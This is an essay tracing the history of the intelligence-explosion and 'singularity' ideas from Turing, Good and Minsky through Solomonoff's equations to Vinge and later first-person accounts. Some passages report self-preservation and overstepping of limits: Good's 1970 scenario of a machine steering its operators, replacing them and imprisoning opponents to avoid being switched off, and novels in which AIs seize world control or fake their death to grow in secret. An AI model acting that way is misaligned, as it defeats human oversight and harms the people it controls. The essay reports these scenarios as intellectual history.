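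Turing also wrote in his article that a machine might help to write its own programs and predict the effects of changes to its own structure, and that this was possible in the near future. Good's 1951 remark about a machine that does its own programming is hardly independent of that. So Turing and Good belong to one line of descent for the premises that machines can think, that a learning machine can start small, that it can work on its own programs, and that it will overtake us.

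The last step is that a better machine would design a still better one, and so on. Turing does not say this in any of these works. Good did, four years after Turing's death. Turing may have said it to him in conversation, but there is no record of it. On the existing evidence, Good took the materials from Turing and drew the conclusion himself, rather as Darwin did with Malthus.

Good could also have got the idea from Ashby. Good, Turing and Ashby all belonged to the Ratio Club, a small group that began meeting in London in 1949 to talk about brains and machines. Good cited Ashby and five other members of the club in his 1965 paper. In 1959 he had cited a chapter by von Neumann in *Automata Studies*, the 1956 volume in which Ashby published the intelligence amplifier, so he very likely looked at Ashby's chapter too.

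Good had certainly read science fiction. He found it curious that people made the point about the explosion "so seldom outside of science fiction", and mentioned, without naming it, a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. The selfish machine in his 1962 essay has the same problem, so he may have known the story by then. His 1958 lecture does not mention fiction. Nothing he published settles whether he got the loop from a magazine or worked it out himself and then noticed that the magazines already had it.

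The idea was not obvious even to people in Good's position. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, who had edited a well-known book on computers to which Turing contributed, said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. A speaker at an engineering meeting said something similar. Good concluded that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the intelligence explosion. Bowden had all the premises and was thinking about the right machine, but it did not occur to him to ask how it could help build its successor.

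### The call of 1970

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) repeated that people might build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that even if the chance of getting the machine soon was small, the effects would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980.

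In the paper, Good also answers those who thought we could just switch the machine off. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, he imagined that the machine would recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It would then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, have them imprisoned. Each step would look like reasonable advice at the time. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

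Hardly anyone responded. The paper attracted some attention because it revealed details of the secret wartime work at Bletchley Park, but nobody seems to have cited its pages on superintelligence until Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed them in 2012. Nobody started the association. The closest equivalent was the institute that Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, twenty years after Good had hoped the discussion would be over.

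### Minsky, the magazines and two novels

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the loop of self-improvement in a popular article in September 1966. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need a basic understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. Given a model of its own workings, it could then apply its problem-solving power to improving itself. Once people had written programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", a "rapid evolutionary process" would begin. The original article added that the machine would improve both itself and its model of itself. This makes the loop complete, because the machine uses the model to find improvements.

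Good assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design another, whereas Minsky asked what a program would need in order to rewrite itself. Minsky reported that the programs of 1966 could improve only programs "much simpler than themselves". This closely resembles von Neumann's claim that machines below a certain level can build only simpler machines. Von Neumann had reportedly defended Minsky's doctoral thesis at Princeton, so the resemblance may not be a coincidence.

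Minsky may have reached the idea independently of Good, but this is unproved, as there is no statement from either man. They knew of each other's work and had several acquaintances in common. Good had called a survey by Minsky "excellent" in 1962, and both contributed to the proceedings of the same London symposium on information theory. In *The Scientist Speculates*, the piece after Good's is by Oliver Selfridge, Minsky's co-author at that symposium. Minsky could easily have read Good's essay four years before his own article. But he had also been working for a decade on programs that solve problems, and improving the program is a natural problem for someone doing that work to think of.

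After 1968 it is much harder to be sure that anyone reached the idea independently, because they could have read it in a magazine and forgotten the source. That December, Playboy published *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), an essay by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke that quoted both Minsky and Good to a readership of millions. Clarke described the loop as "a kind of chain reaction" in which machines would rapidly improve themselves, leading to "a mental explosion" after a few computer generations of perhaps a few months each.

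The wording of some versions shows where they came from. In 1974 the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that the survival of man may depend on "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good's 1965 paper begins with the same sentence, except that Good wrote "depends". Lukasiewicz is very unlikely to have come up with that wording independently, though he could easily have reached the same argument on his own.

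The idea had also spread to fiction. In *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the former British naval officer D. F. Jones, the United States puts a computer in charge of its nuclear weapons and finds that the Soviet Union has one as well. The two computers link up and take control of the world, which Muehlhauser says self-improvement made possible. Good had predicted a similar link in 1962. He wrote that if the first two machines were built in America and Russia, they would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine, perhaps by satellite. He called this a possible route to world government, and he seems to have welcomed the prospect.

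There is no sign that Jones had read Good, and the Cold War is enough to explain why both thought of an American and a Russian machine. Cade, a non-fiction writer, also argued in 1966 that rivalry between nations would lead each to hand its decisions to a machine. The idea of an arms race between machines therefore seems to be a case of multiple discovery, with newspapers as the common source. This is much weaker evidence for multiple discovery of the self-improvement loop, which is only a small part of Jones's plot.

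In *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) by Thomas J. Ryan, a program learns to break into other computers and spread through them. Later it finds ways to increase its own intelligence, starts to protect itself and gather resources, and fakes its own death so it can grow in secret. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) had already described a program that spreads by itself. Self-improvement also had several precedents, from Campbell to *Playboy*, but there is no evidence of which ones Ryan knew, if any.

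### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, the AI researcher whose shrinking generations appeared earlier, was the first of these authors to put the loop into an equation. He did so in a short paper in a management journal, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which lists milestones from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI got its name, to a machine with many times the capacity of all computer scientists together.

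One milestone is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and he reported that people had already tried to build one. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to find good rules of thumb for its own use.

The equations do not need a machine of that kind. They start at a time when AI systems can do the work of human computer scientists and are cheap enough to matter. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with $c = 1$ at the start. Let $x$ be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Let $R$ be the amount spent each year on machines that do computer science. In these units, $R = 1$ means spending enough in a year, at the starting price, to double the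 community. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = Acx.$$

In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the money buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. In Solomonoff's day it doubled about every four years with the human community alone, which makes $A = (\ln 2)/4 \approx 0.173$. The two equations form a feedback loop, because more researchers make computers cheaper, which lets the money add still more researchers.

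To solve them, divide the second equation by the first, which removes the time:

$$\frac{dx}{dc} = \frac{Ac}{R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 1 + \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2R}.$$

Putting this back into the first equation gives the result that Solomonoff printed:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2}.$$

When $c$ is large, only the term in $c^2$ matters. A community twice the size then grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times form the halving series again and add up to a finite total. For any positive $R$, however small, $c$ therefore becomes infinite at a definite date $T$, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

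| Yearly spending $R$ | $T$ in the paper | $T$ by exact integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The printed figures are about a tenth of a year too long, probably because he calculated them in small steps, but the error does not matter. Spending has surprisingly little effect on the timing, since cutting it to a hundredth delays the infinity point by only about 17 years.

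Solomonoff then estimated when this would happen. He guessed that in 1985 hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand of these machines, about one for each creative computer scientist, would cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million by 2025, when his equations start. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on means $R = 0.1$, and the equations reach infinity about 11 years later, in 2036.

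He did not believe in the infinity. An infinity in science, he remarked, usually means that the equations have stopped being valid, and the weak point here was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. But he thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. People would then have to absorb about a century of inventions in a single year.

That claim depends on the weak point more than it seems to. With $R = 0.1$, the model reaches $c = 100$ only about six weeks before the infinity point, and by then a dollar must buy nearly 8,700 times as much computing power as it did 11 years earlier. Solomonoff expected technologies already in sight to provide "several more orders of magnitude", but the forty years before the start would have used up three of them. Beyond that, he admitted he had only faith, based on past performance. The equations also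 assume that researchers never get in one another's way and that new ideas never become harder to find. Both effects slow progress in the later model that Ord describes.

In an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that one large machine would be worth more than the same capacity divided among many scientists, because its parts could share all their information, while people have to put their thoughts into words. He thought this would speed up the process. But in his equations, the machines become cheaper and more numerous, never more intelligent. Like most of the models economists have built since, the equations describe an explosion of labour.

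Solomonoff's paper cites Minsky but not Good. Solomonoff and Minsky had known each other for decades. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff was one of about ten people at the Dartmouth conference, which Minsky helped to organise, and stayed for the whole summer. The equations and the infinity point seem to be his own, but the idea that a machine might work on improving itself was by then common among his colleagues.

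### Which versions look independent

| Author | Year | Loop or precursor | Known contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 1863 | Precursor | Had read Darwin |
| Campbell | 1932, 1935 | Loop, in fiction | None known |
| Von Neumann | 1948, 1949 | Precursor, very close | Knew Turing |
| Turing | 1951 | Precursor | Cites Butler; knew von Neumann, Good and Ashby |
| McCulloch | 1952 | Precursor, close | Credits von Neumann |
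| Ashby | 1956 | Precursor | Knew Turing and Good |
| Good | 1951 | Precursor | Worked with Turing |
| Good | 1959 to 1970 | Loop | Turing, Ashby, science fiction |
| Lem | 1964 | Precursor | Had read Ashby |
| Minsky | 1966 | Loop | Knew von Neumann; Good cites him |
| Jones | 1966 | Loop, in fiction | None known |
| Ryan | 1977 | Loop, in fiction | None known |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Loop | Knew Minsky |

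Muehlhauser concluded from his timeline that people altered these ideas little by little as they passed them on over many decades, and that no handful of geniuses produced them. This is plainly right for several pairs of writers. Turing had read Butler, McCulloch was explaining von Neumann, Lem was building on Ashby, and Lukasiewicz was working from Good's text or his memory of it.

Campbell and von Neumann look like the most independent pair. Nothing connects them, and borrowing would be hard to explain because Campbell came to the subject through a war story and von Neumann through a theorem about construction. But von Neumann had only part of the self-improvement loop. Campbell and Good both had all of it, but Good liked science fiction and may have found the idea there. Good and Minsky had separate reasons to think of the loop, but also too many ways of hearing about it to be considered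 clearly independent. Solomonoff's equations look new compared with Good's work, but his account of the loop does not.

These publications give surprisingly little clear evidence of independent discovery. The self-improvement loop appears in magazine fiction by 1935 at the latest and in a scientist's 1958 lecture, which may or may not have drawn on the fiction. Everyone who published a later version could have already met the idea, though not all of them necessarily had. Jones and Ryan may each have thought of it independently, but this is hard to check because novelists rarely list their sources.

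## How Vernor Vinge reached the idea and named it

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), the novelist who gave the Singularity its name, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and for many years wrote almost entirely during his summers and Christmas breaks. Interviewers often asked him about the Singularity, and his answers, stories and essays show fairly well how he reached the idea. However, he never seems to have said when he first read Good or when he learned that von Neumann had used the word before him.

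### The story nobody could write

Vinge's first attempt at science fiction was about a person whose intelligence is enhanced by a computer. According to Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), his younger sister persuaded him to put it aside and write about a chimpanzee instead. Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) says he wrote the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", in 1962, as a high school senior. It came out in March 1966 in *Analog*, formerly *Astounding*.

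John W. Campbell, who had written three decades earlier about machines that build better machines, was still the editor of *Analog*. When Vinge returned to the idea of a superhuman person, Campbell turned him down, saying, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." According to Ramshackle Vampire, Vinge had submitted the story he first put aside. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), relying on an overview by the writer Ted Chiang, reports that he proposed a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!". Both accounts are second-hand and were written decades later, but they agree on Campbell's reason.

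A writer can make a hero stronger than anyone alive just by saying so. Intelligence is harder to write, because readers want to see it at work. If the hero escapes from prison with a brilliant plan, the author has to think of it, and it will be only as brilliant as the author.

Authors can portray a hero somewhat smarter than themselves by spending a month on a plan that the hero makes in a second, or by arranging the facts so that the hero's guesses come true. This may be enough for what Vinge later called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster. It doesn't help with strong superhumanity, where the mind is also of a better kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. If it wouldn't, extra writing time won't let a human author portray a strongly superhuman mind.

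Classics of Science Fiction calls Campbell's view silly, since his magazine had described space travel decades before NASA existed. But an author can write about a rocket without building one, while telling a story from inside a superhuman mind requires having its thoughts. The objection works better for stories that show such a mind from outside, as Campbell himself had done in "The Last Evolution".

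Vinge soon had the same difficulty with whole settings that he had had with one character. He liked stories about interstellar empires, but if people create superhuman minds before they reach the stars, a realistic story set that far ahead has to include those minds. By 1993 he was writing that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, felt "an opaque wall across the future."

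Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that a writer can get around the wall either by having an enormous disaster set technology back or by inventing a limit on progress. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he made superhuman intelligence impossible in certain parts of the galaxy. He admitted that this was a magical assumption, which he made so that he could keep writing about characters he and his readers could understand.

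Good had asked what a machine more intelligent than people would do next, while Vinge asked how much a person could know about such a mind. That question led him to call the event the Singularity.

### From a conference panel to a NASA symposium

Vinge told Blaschke that he first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan were also on the panel, and that Minsky was at the conference. Vinge had remarked that what happened after superhuman intelligence arrived would be fundamentally unintelligible. Other inventions have had surprising consequences, but people could understand them afterwards. He compared the difference to explaining our world to Mark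 Twain, who would grasp it within a day or two of arriving by time machine, and to a goldfish, which could never understand it. He thought the word probably occurred to him while he was speaking.

All of this is Vinge's own recollection, at least 21 years after the event, and in the interview with Blaschke he gives the year once as 1982 and once, in passing, as 1981. Better evidence comes from the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which carried a one-page opinion piece by Vinge. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces a scan of the page and presents it as the very first use of the term in its present sense. It was at least the first in print. Vinge must have written it by the end of 1982, which fits his date for the panel.

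His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) builds its plot around the writer's problem. The characters have a device that surrounds them with a "bobble", inside which no time passes. Those who come out after about 2250 find the cities of Earth empty and in ruins, and differ about where everyone went. Two astronauts suggest that humanity became so intelligent that it left for some other kind of existence. On Ramshackle Vampire's reading, Vinge favoured this theory, though the novel never confirms it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also treats the Singularity as implied. The bobbles let Vinge put the event in the middle of the story without describing it, because everyone who could have explained it has gone.

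The novel offers a glimpse of the approach to the Singularity. In the early twenty-third century, a group of slightly superhuman people work out how to distil antimatter from the sun and build a time machine. Only two years later, a slightly more intelligent group finds these projects boring.

Vinge set out the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute on 30 and 31 March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. An acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He was less exact two years later, when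 he told *Wired* that if his ideas were true, it would happen within fifty years (Kelly, 1995, *Singular Visionary*).

Vinge's 1993 paper describes the loop of self-improvement in one sentence. He saw no reason why faster progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent beings, "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this by comparing it to evolution. Animals can adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to do this at much higher speeds would bring a change as big as the one from animals to humans. The comparison makes rapid progress more believable, but it doesn't show that each new mind could design a better one.

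Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Brains might be far more powerful than most researchers thought, and computers might stop improving before they caught up, because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required. The result would be some very powerful hardware but no "intellectual runaway", which he called the essence of the Singularity. Earlier in the same paper he had written that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He presumably expected both together, but someone could build one superhuman mind that then fails to improve itself. His two statements imply different answers about whether that would count as the Singularity, and later arguments over what the word means start from this difference.

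### What the word compares

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because it becomes infinite. Take two quantities that both start at 1 and grow at first by 10 percent a year:

$$x(t) = e^{t/10} \qquad\text{and}\qquad y(t) = \frac{10}{10-t}$$

The first is exponential. It reaches about 2.5 after nine years and 2.7 after ten, and although it grows forever, it is finite on every date. The second grows faster the larger it gets. It reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, but it has no value at ten years because the formula divides by zero. Only the second has a singularity, and Solomonoff's infinity point was a singularity of this kind.

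Vinge told Kelly that he chose the name because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He did not mean a point at which a function goes infinite, although he was a mathematician and people often assume he did. Kelly brought up that meaning and asked what it meant for a culture, and Vinge did not mention infinity in his answer. In 1993 he had called the change "an exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has no singularity. He also told Blaschke that his background in mathematics gave him no special qualification for conclusions of this kind.

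Vinge told Lightspeed that he had a black hole in mind on the panel. According to general relativity, matter inside a black hole collapses to a state where quantities in the theory become infinite and its equations no longer give answers. Physicists also call this state a singularity. The event horizon surrounds the singularity, and an observer outside the horizon can learn only a few things about the black hole, such as its mass and spin. Vinge's comparison was with this lack of information, so "horizon" would have been the more accurate word, though the breakdown of the equations also fits his remark that we will have to discard our models.

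The physics analogy only partly fits, because an event horizon hides the inside from every outside observer, however clever, while Vinge's limit depends on the observer's intelligence. The goldfish can't follow a conversation that Mark Twain could. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Vinge met at the 1982 conference, made this objection at once. In a 2008 interview published by Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled that Moravec agreed with everything except the word. Moravec said that the change would be smooth and quite clear to someone whose own intelligence was rising, and that "I intend to ride that curve".

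Vinge largely accepted this, saying that the unintelligibility might be moot if people became more intelligent along the way. The objection fits the horizon of a black hole rather well, since a person falling into a large enough one would notice nothing special on crossing it, but it fits the singularity at the centre much less well because nobody could pass through that smoothly.

Vinge also made predictions about what lies beyond the wall. In the 1993 paper he expected superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He later told Lightspeed that technology after the Singularity could easily give people lifespans of a thousand years. Yet by his own account, things beyond that point are completely unknowable. Perhaps he meant that we can foresee some of what such minds could do but not what they would want or choose, which is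 a more modest claim and easier to defend. A shorter version, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, also leaves room for this reading, because there he wrote that we must discard "our old models", and new ones might take their place.

### Von Neumann's word and Good's runaway

The source for von Neumann's use of the word is a tribute that his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in May 1958, the year after von Neumann died. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster, as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity". Ulam was paraphrasing, and he gave no date for the conversation. Orban places the idea in the 1940s, while Vinge listed it under the 1950s.

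"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which both men would have known. It describes a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, rather than settling down or simply growing without limit. For example, as $z$ approaches zero, $e^{1/z}$ grows without limit from the positive side and approaches zero from the negative side. If von Neumann meant this, his idea was closer to Vinge's unpredictability than to infinite growth. But Ulam may have meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

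Vinge quoted the sentence in 1993 and was probably right that it concerns normal progress, because it refers to technology and human life but not to a new kind of mind. Von Neumann had lectured in 1949 on machines that build more complicated machines. He may have connected such machines with this progress, but nothing in Ulam's report does so. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential, because without them, he thought, progress would lead to "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In 2008 he went further and said that the incomprehensibly fast progress von Neumann described probably would not happen without them.

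Vinge was more generous to Good. He quoted Good's 1965 argument, wrote that it had "captured the essence of the runaway", and complained only that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His complaint is fair to the passage he quoted, where Good's one safeguard is that the machine be docile, but less fair to Good's work as a whole. Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race in a 1958 lecture, and in 1970 had imagined step by step how a machine might get the better of its operators. Vinge cited neither work and may well not have known them, since hardly anyone did.

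Vinge's 1993 paper shows that he had read Good by then, but it is unclear when he first did so. Ten years later he told Blaschke "I've discovered" that Good had written a very clear-cut paper on these ideas, which sounds like something he found after forming his own view, but he did not say when. In a note to the 1993 paper, Vinge wanted to cite Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which says roughly that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He could not find the source, but clearly remembered hearing about the rule sometime in the 1960s. So he had probably come across Good's name two decades before the panel. It is not known whether he heard about the ultraintelligent machine at the same time, and he may not have known himself.

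There is even less evidence about whether Vinge took the word from von Neumann. Vinge knew von Neumann's phrase by March 1993. A mathematician could easily have read Ulam's tribute in a journal at any time after 1958, and people often remember a striking word without its source. But Vinge's account of how the word came to him involves a black hole and doesn't mention von Neumann. The two men also used the word for different things, so Vinge quite possibly came up with it himself.

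### How independent was Vinge?

"Bookworm, Run!" dates from 1966 at the latest, but it seems to be only a precursor. Vinge described it to Blaschke as a story about amplified intelligence that mentions at the end how radically things might change. That description doesn't include an amplified mind building a better amplifier. The two groups in *Marooned in Realtime* come closer to that idea, and the 1993 paper states it explicitly, but Vinge had read Good by then. His early record is therefore much stronger evidence that he independently reached the idea of superhuman minds and their strangeness than that he independently reached the idea of self-improvement.

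Vinge told Blaschke that he was "quite familiar with science fiction" when he started, and by the 1960s the magazines had been printing versions of the loop for thirty years. His 1993 paper cites "Kings Who Die", a Poul Anderson story about a direct link between a brain and a computer. The story came out in March 1962, the year Vinge reportedly wrote "Bookworm, Run!", and he may have read it before he started or long afterwards. Campbell, who had published the loop before Vinge was born, could also have passed it on, though the only thing he is reported to have told Vinge is that the story could not work.

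Nearly all the testimony comes from Vinge, and much of it was given years after the events. But he probably didn't exaggerate his originality, because he claimed so little. He told Lightspeed that the idea of superhuman machine intelligence went back at least to the 1950s, that the idea that it would be incomprehensible was "probably lurking out there too", and that his only special contribution on the panel was the term.

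Vinge also told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress run into the problem "for the most part independently". He offered no evidence for this, and his own case is too mixed to provide much. Moravec was one example he could have given. When Vinge explained the Singularity to him in 1982, months before the word appeared in print, Moravec "already knew all this", though Vinge did not say how.

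## First-person accounts of finding the idea and its name

Like Moravec, one member of the Extropians list, an email list of technological optimists, seems to have had the idea before hearing its name. In *origin of ideas, civilization, reading list* (5 August 2001), the member asked how many others on the list felt they had come up with the Singularity themselves. "I feel like I did," the member wrote, and described being surprised to find a whole organisation based largely on the concept. The member also wondered how much important ideas owe to particular people, since somebody would almost surely have discovered natural selection without Darwin and Wallace.

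Other people learned the idea and the name together, or came across the name while looking for something else. Only someone who had the idea before learning its name can claim to have reached it independently.

### People who had the idea first

The member who asked the question did describe the self-improvement loop, in a message later the same day that Anders Sandberg (2001), a Swedish researcher on the list, quoted in his reply. The member wrote that once people create an AI that is "more proficient in creating AI" than they are, it can create one superior to itself, starting a cycle that leads to godlike intelligence. This is more careful than some published versions because it requires skill at making AI, not just general intelligence. The member did not much care how fast or how predictable the cycle would be, and was "just awestruck by the potential". Good stressed the speed and Vinge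 the unpredictability, so someone who was only repeating other list members would probably have mentioned one or the other. Still, the member wrote this after finding the list, so it is weak evidence of what they had thought before.

Three other members answered the question that day, and none claimed to have thought of the idea independently. One had got it from Vinge's fiction. Another said that H. G. Wells and George Orwell had already predicted the basic concept, and that every generation believes it is on the edge of some cataclysmic change. The third cited Plato and Aristotle, who taught that the best people should become godlike through reasoning, and said the list's members had only replaced reasoning with genetic engineering and AI. The last two made the mistake that Merton called adumbrationism. The older writers expected or wanted a great change, but neither member attributed to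 them the idea of a machine that makes a better machine.

The member who had read Vinge objected that the Singularity was "a simple forward extrapolation of well-understood phenomena". If so, people should reach it independently quite often. Sandberg replied that the way technology feeds back on intelligence, culture and the economy was hardly simple or well understood. They may both have been right, since the feedback loop is easy to state but its consequences are very hard to work out. The member who had started the discussion decided the next day that nobody could be certain where new ideas come from.

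Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose laboratory helped develop the neural networks behind much speech recognition and machine translation, dates his idea to his teens in Bavaria. He worshipped Einstein and thought of becoming a physicist. He told Bloomberg for *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget* that he then realised there was one more thing a person could do, "which is build a better physicist". The reporter wrote that this goal had obsessed him for four decades. The blog post *AGI in the Alps* quoted the profile in May 2018, so he must have formed the goal in the late 1970s. *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a profile on the website of his Swiss university, USI, puts the start at "age 15 or so" and describes the goal as building a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retiring.

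Schmidhuber's joke about retiring comes close to the idea of a self-improving machine, because he can stop work only if the machine will do whatever work is left, presumably including improving itself. But in the version he gave Bloomberg, he wanted to build something that "learns to become smarter than a human". On its own, that is a precursor to the idea, like Turing's talk in Manchester, because a machine that is better than humans at physics may not be better at building such machines.

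Recursive self-improvement comes up most clearly in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, but the interviewer introduced it by asking when Schmidhuber had first dreamed of AI systems "that self improve recursively". Schmidhuber answered that it was when he was a teenager and went on to talk about physics. He had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2009, nine years before the Bloomberg interview, so he knew the name by then. At fifteen he wanted to build a machine cleverer than himself, and he may well have asked what the machine would do next, but these interviews do not establish whether he did.

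Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky helped to found, once told Luke Muehlhauser that the intelligence explosion occurred to him as soon as he became a physicalist, someone who thinks that minds are wholly physical, though he did not yet have a term for it. Muehlhauser, who succeeded him at the institute, passed the story on but thought Vassar was probably exaggerating.

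The inference from physicalism might be that if a brain is a mechanism, people can in principle find out how it works and build a better one, and whoever has the better brain can carry on the work. But this also requires that science keeps progressing and that an improved brain is better at improving brains. Many people have accepted physicalism without thinking of either, much as most of Malthus's readers did not think of natural selection. Vassar may have filled in these steps so quickly that he did not notice them, or he may have added them years later when he told the story.

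In about 2010 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, wrote that they had failed secondary school and had nevertheless come up with "such ideas" before hearing of his institute. The commenter concluded that novelists who wrote about the Singularity had probably done so too. If the ideas were that easy to reach, the commenter found it odd that well-informed outsiders were not more worried, and wanted to hear from some of them before giving the institute any more weight. Most people would instead become more confident in an idea because they had thought of it themselves.

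The other is an author on the Effective Altruism Forum who posted a brief speculation that a self-improving AI would soon lead to AI as capable as people. People in the field then pointed the author to three publications. In a longer essay, written in about 2022, the author reported that these had strengthened the argument and greatly shortened the expected wait for human-level AI. The author put the chance of it arriving within 15 years at more than 80 percent.

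Unlike the others, this author published a text before the reading that changed their mind. But the reading may have only supported an idea they already had. The longer essay quotes Good's argument and mentions the opening of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a popular book from 2017 that begins with a story about a machine that designs better versions of itself. If the author read the story before writing the first post, the post shows only that they were thinking about an idea they had already read about.

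The table applies the four questions about independence to these five people.

| Who | Loop or precursor | Dated record from before the name | Known reading | Who reports it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List member, 2001 | Loop, stated after finding the list | None given | Not stated | The member, after an unknown delay |
| Schmidhuber | Precursor, possibly the loop | None given | Not stated, though he admired Einstein | Himself, about 40 years later |
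| Vassar | Loop | None given | Not stated | Muehlhauser, at second hand |
| LessWrong commenter | Unclear | None given | Not stated | The commenter, after an unknown delay |
| Forum author | Loop | An earlier post, but perhaps not from before the name | AI research, *Life 3.0* | The author, soon afterwards |

None of them has produced a dated record like the imaginary teenager's notebook. The list member's claim seems the most believable because it is modest and includes a clear statement of the loop, but it still relies on memory.

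One could easily add a sixth row by mistake for a 23-year-old software engineer who introduced himself on LessWrong. He had dreamed since childhood of living to see a machine with general intelligence, but had apparently never thought of one improving itself. When other members explained that such a machine might rewrite itself and rapidly outgrow everybody, he said that he did not expect it to happen suddenly and that it would be time to worry when machines reached the level of a five-year-old. If he had come to believe in the idea, he might have remembered his childhood dream ten years later as an early version of it.

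### Page 47

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians list how he came across the idea of the Singularity in a library book and what had become of his first beliefs about it.

He had grown up with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a 1990 book by Ed Regis about scientists with extravagant plans for the human future. He wanted to move his mind into a computer, free it from pain and make it faster, build his own planet, and walk through the worlds of his favourite novels. He later judged that these dreams had a "shiny cyberspace finish" but were no more imaginative than the interstellar empires Vinge had wanted as a boy.

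Then he borrowed a collection of Vinge's stories, *True Names and Other Dangers*. In the second paragraph of page 47 he read that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and that the world would then pass beyond our understanding. He thought "Yes, he's right", and then that he had found his life's work. Within months he published an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity".

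Yudkowsky did not claim to have had the idea already. The sentence he read is about the limit to prediction and does not mention a machine that improves itself, which became the centre of his later work. Perhaps he found the idea of self-improvement elsewhere in the book, or worked it out that day. His quick agreement suggests that he already had most of the premises, since anyone who expects to run on a computer and think faster is close to asking what people would do with faster minds. But agreeing at once with an idea you read is different from thinking of it yourself, even if the two feel alike afterwards.

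By September 1998, he thought large parts of the essay were wrong. His new dream had turned out to be "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". He had been sure that the Powers, Vinge's word for superhuman minds, would be ethical, and had inferred that he would survive and become one of them. He still believed they would be ethical, but he no longer concluded that he would survive, because he thought an ethical Power might take people apart for their atoms. He had also assumed that the Powers would have no reason to erase people unless people threatened them, and he now accepted that efficiency alone might be reason enough.

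He said he was willing to accept that life might be meaningless, and that the only reward for his work might be a painful death for himself, his family and all of humanity. But he kept the conclusion he had drawn in the library, and called the Singularity "the only sane way to go". He argued that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so there was no point in putting it off, and that humanity would die out within a billion years in any case.

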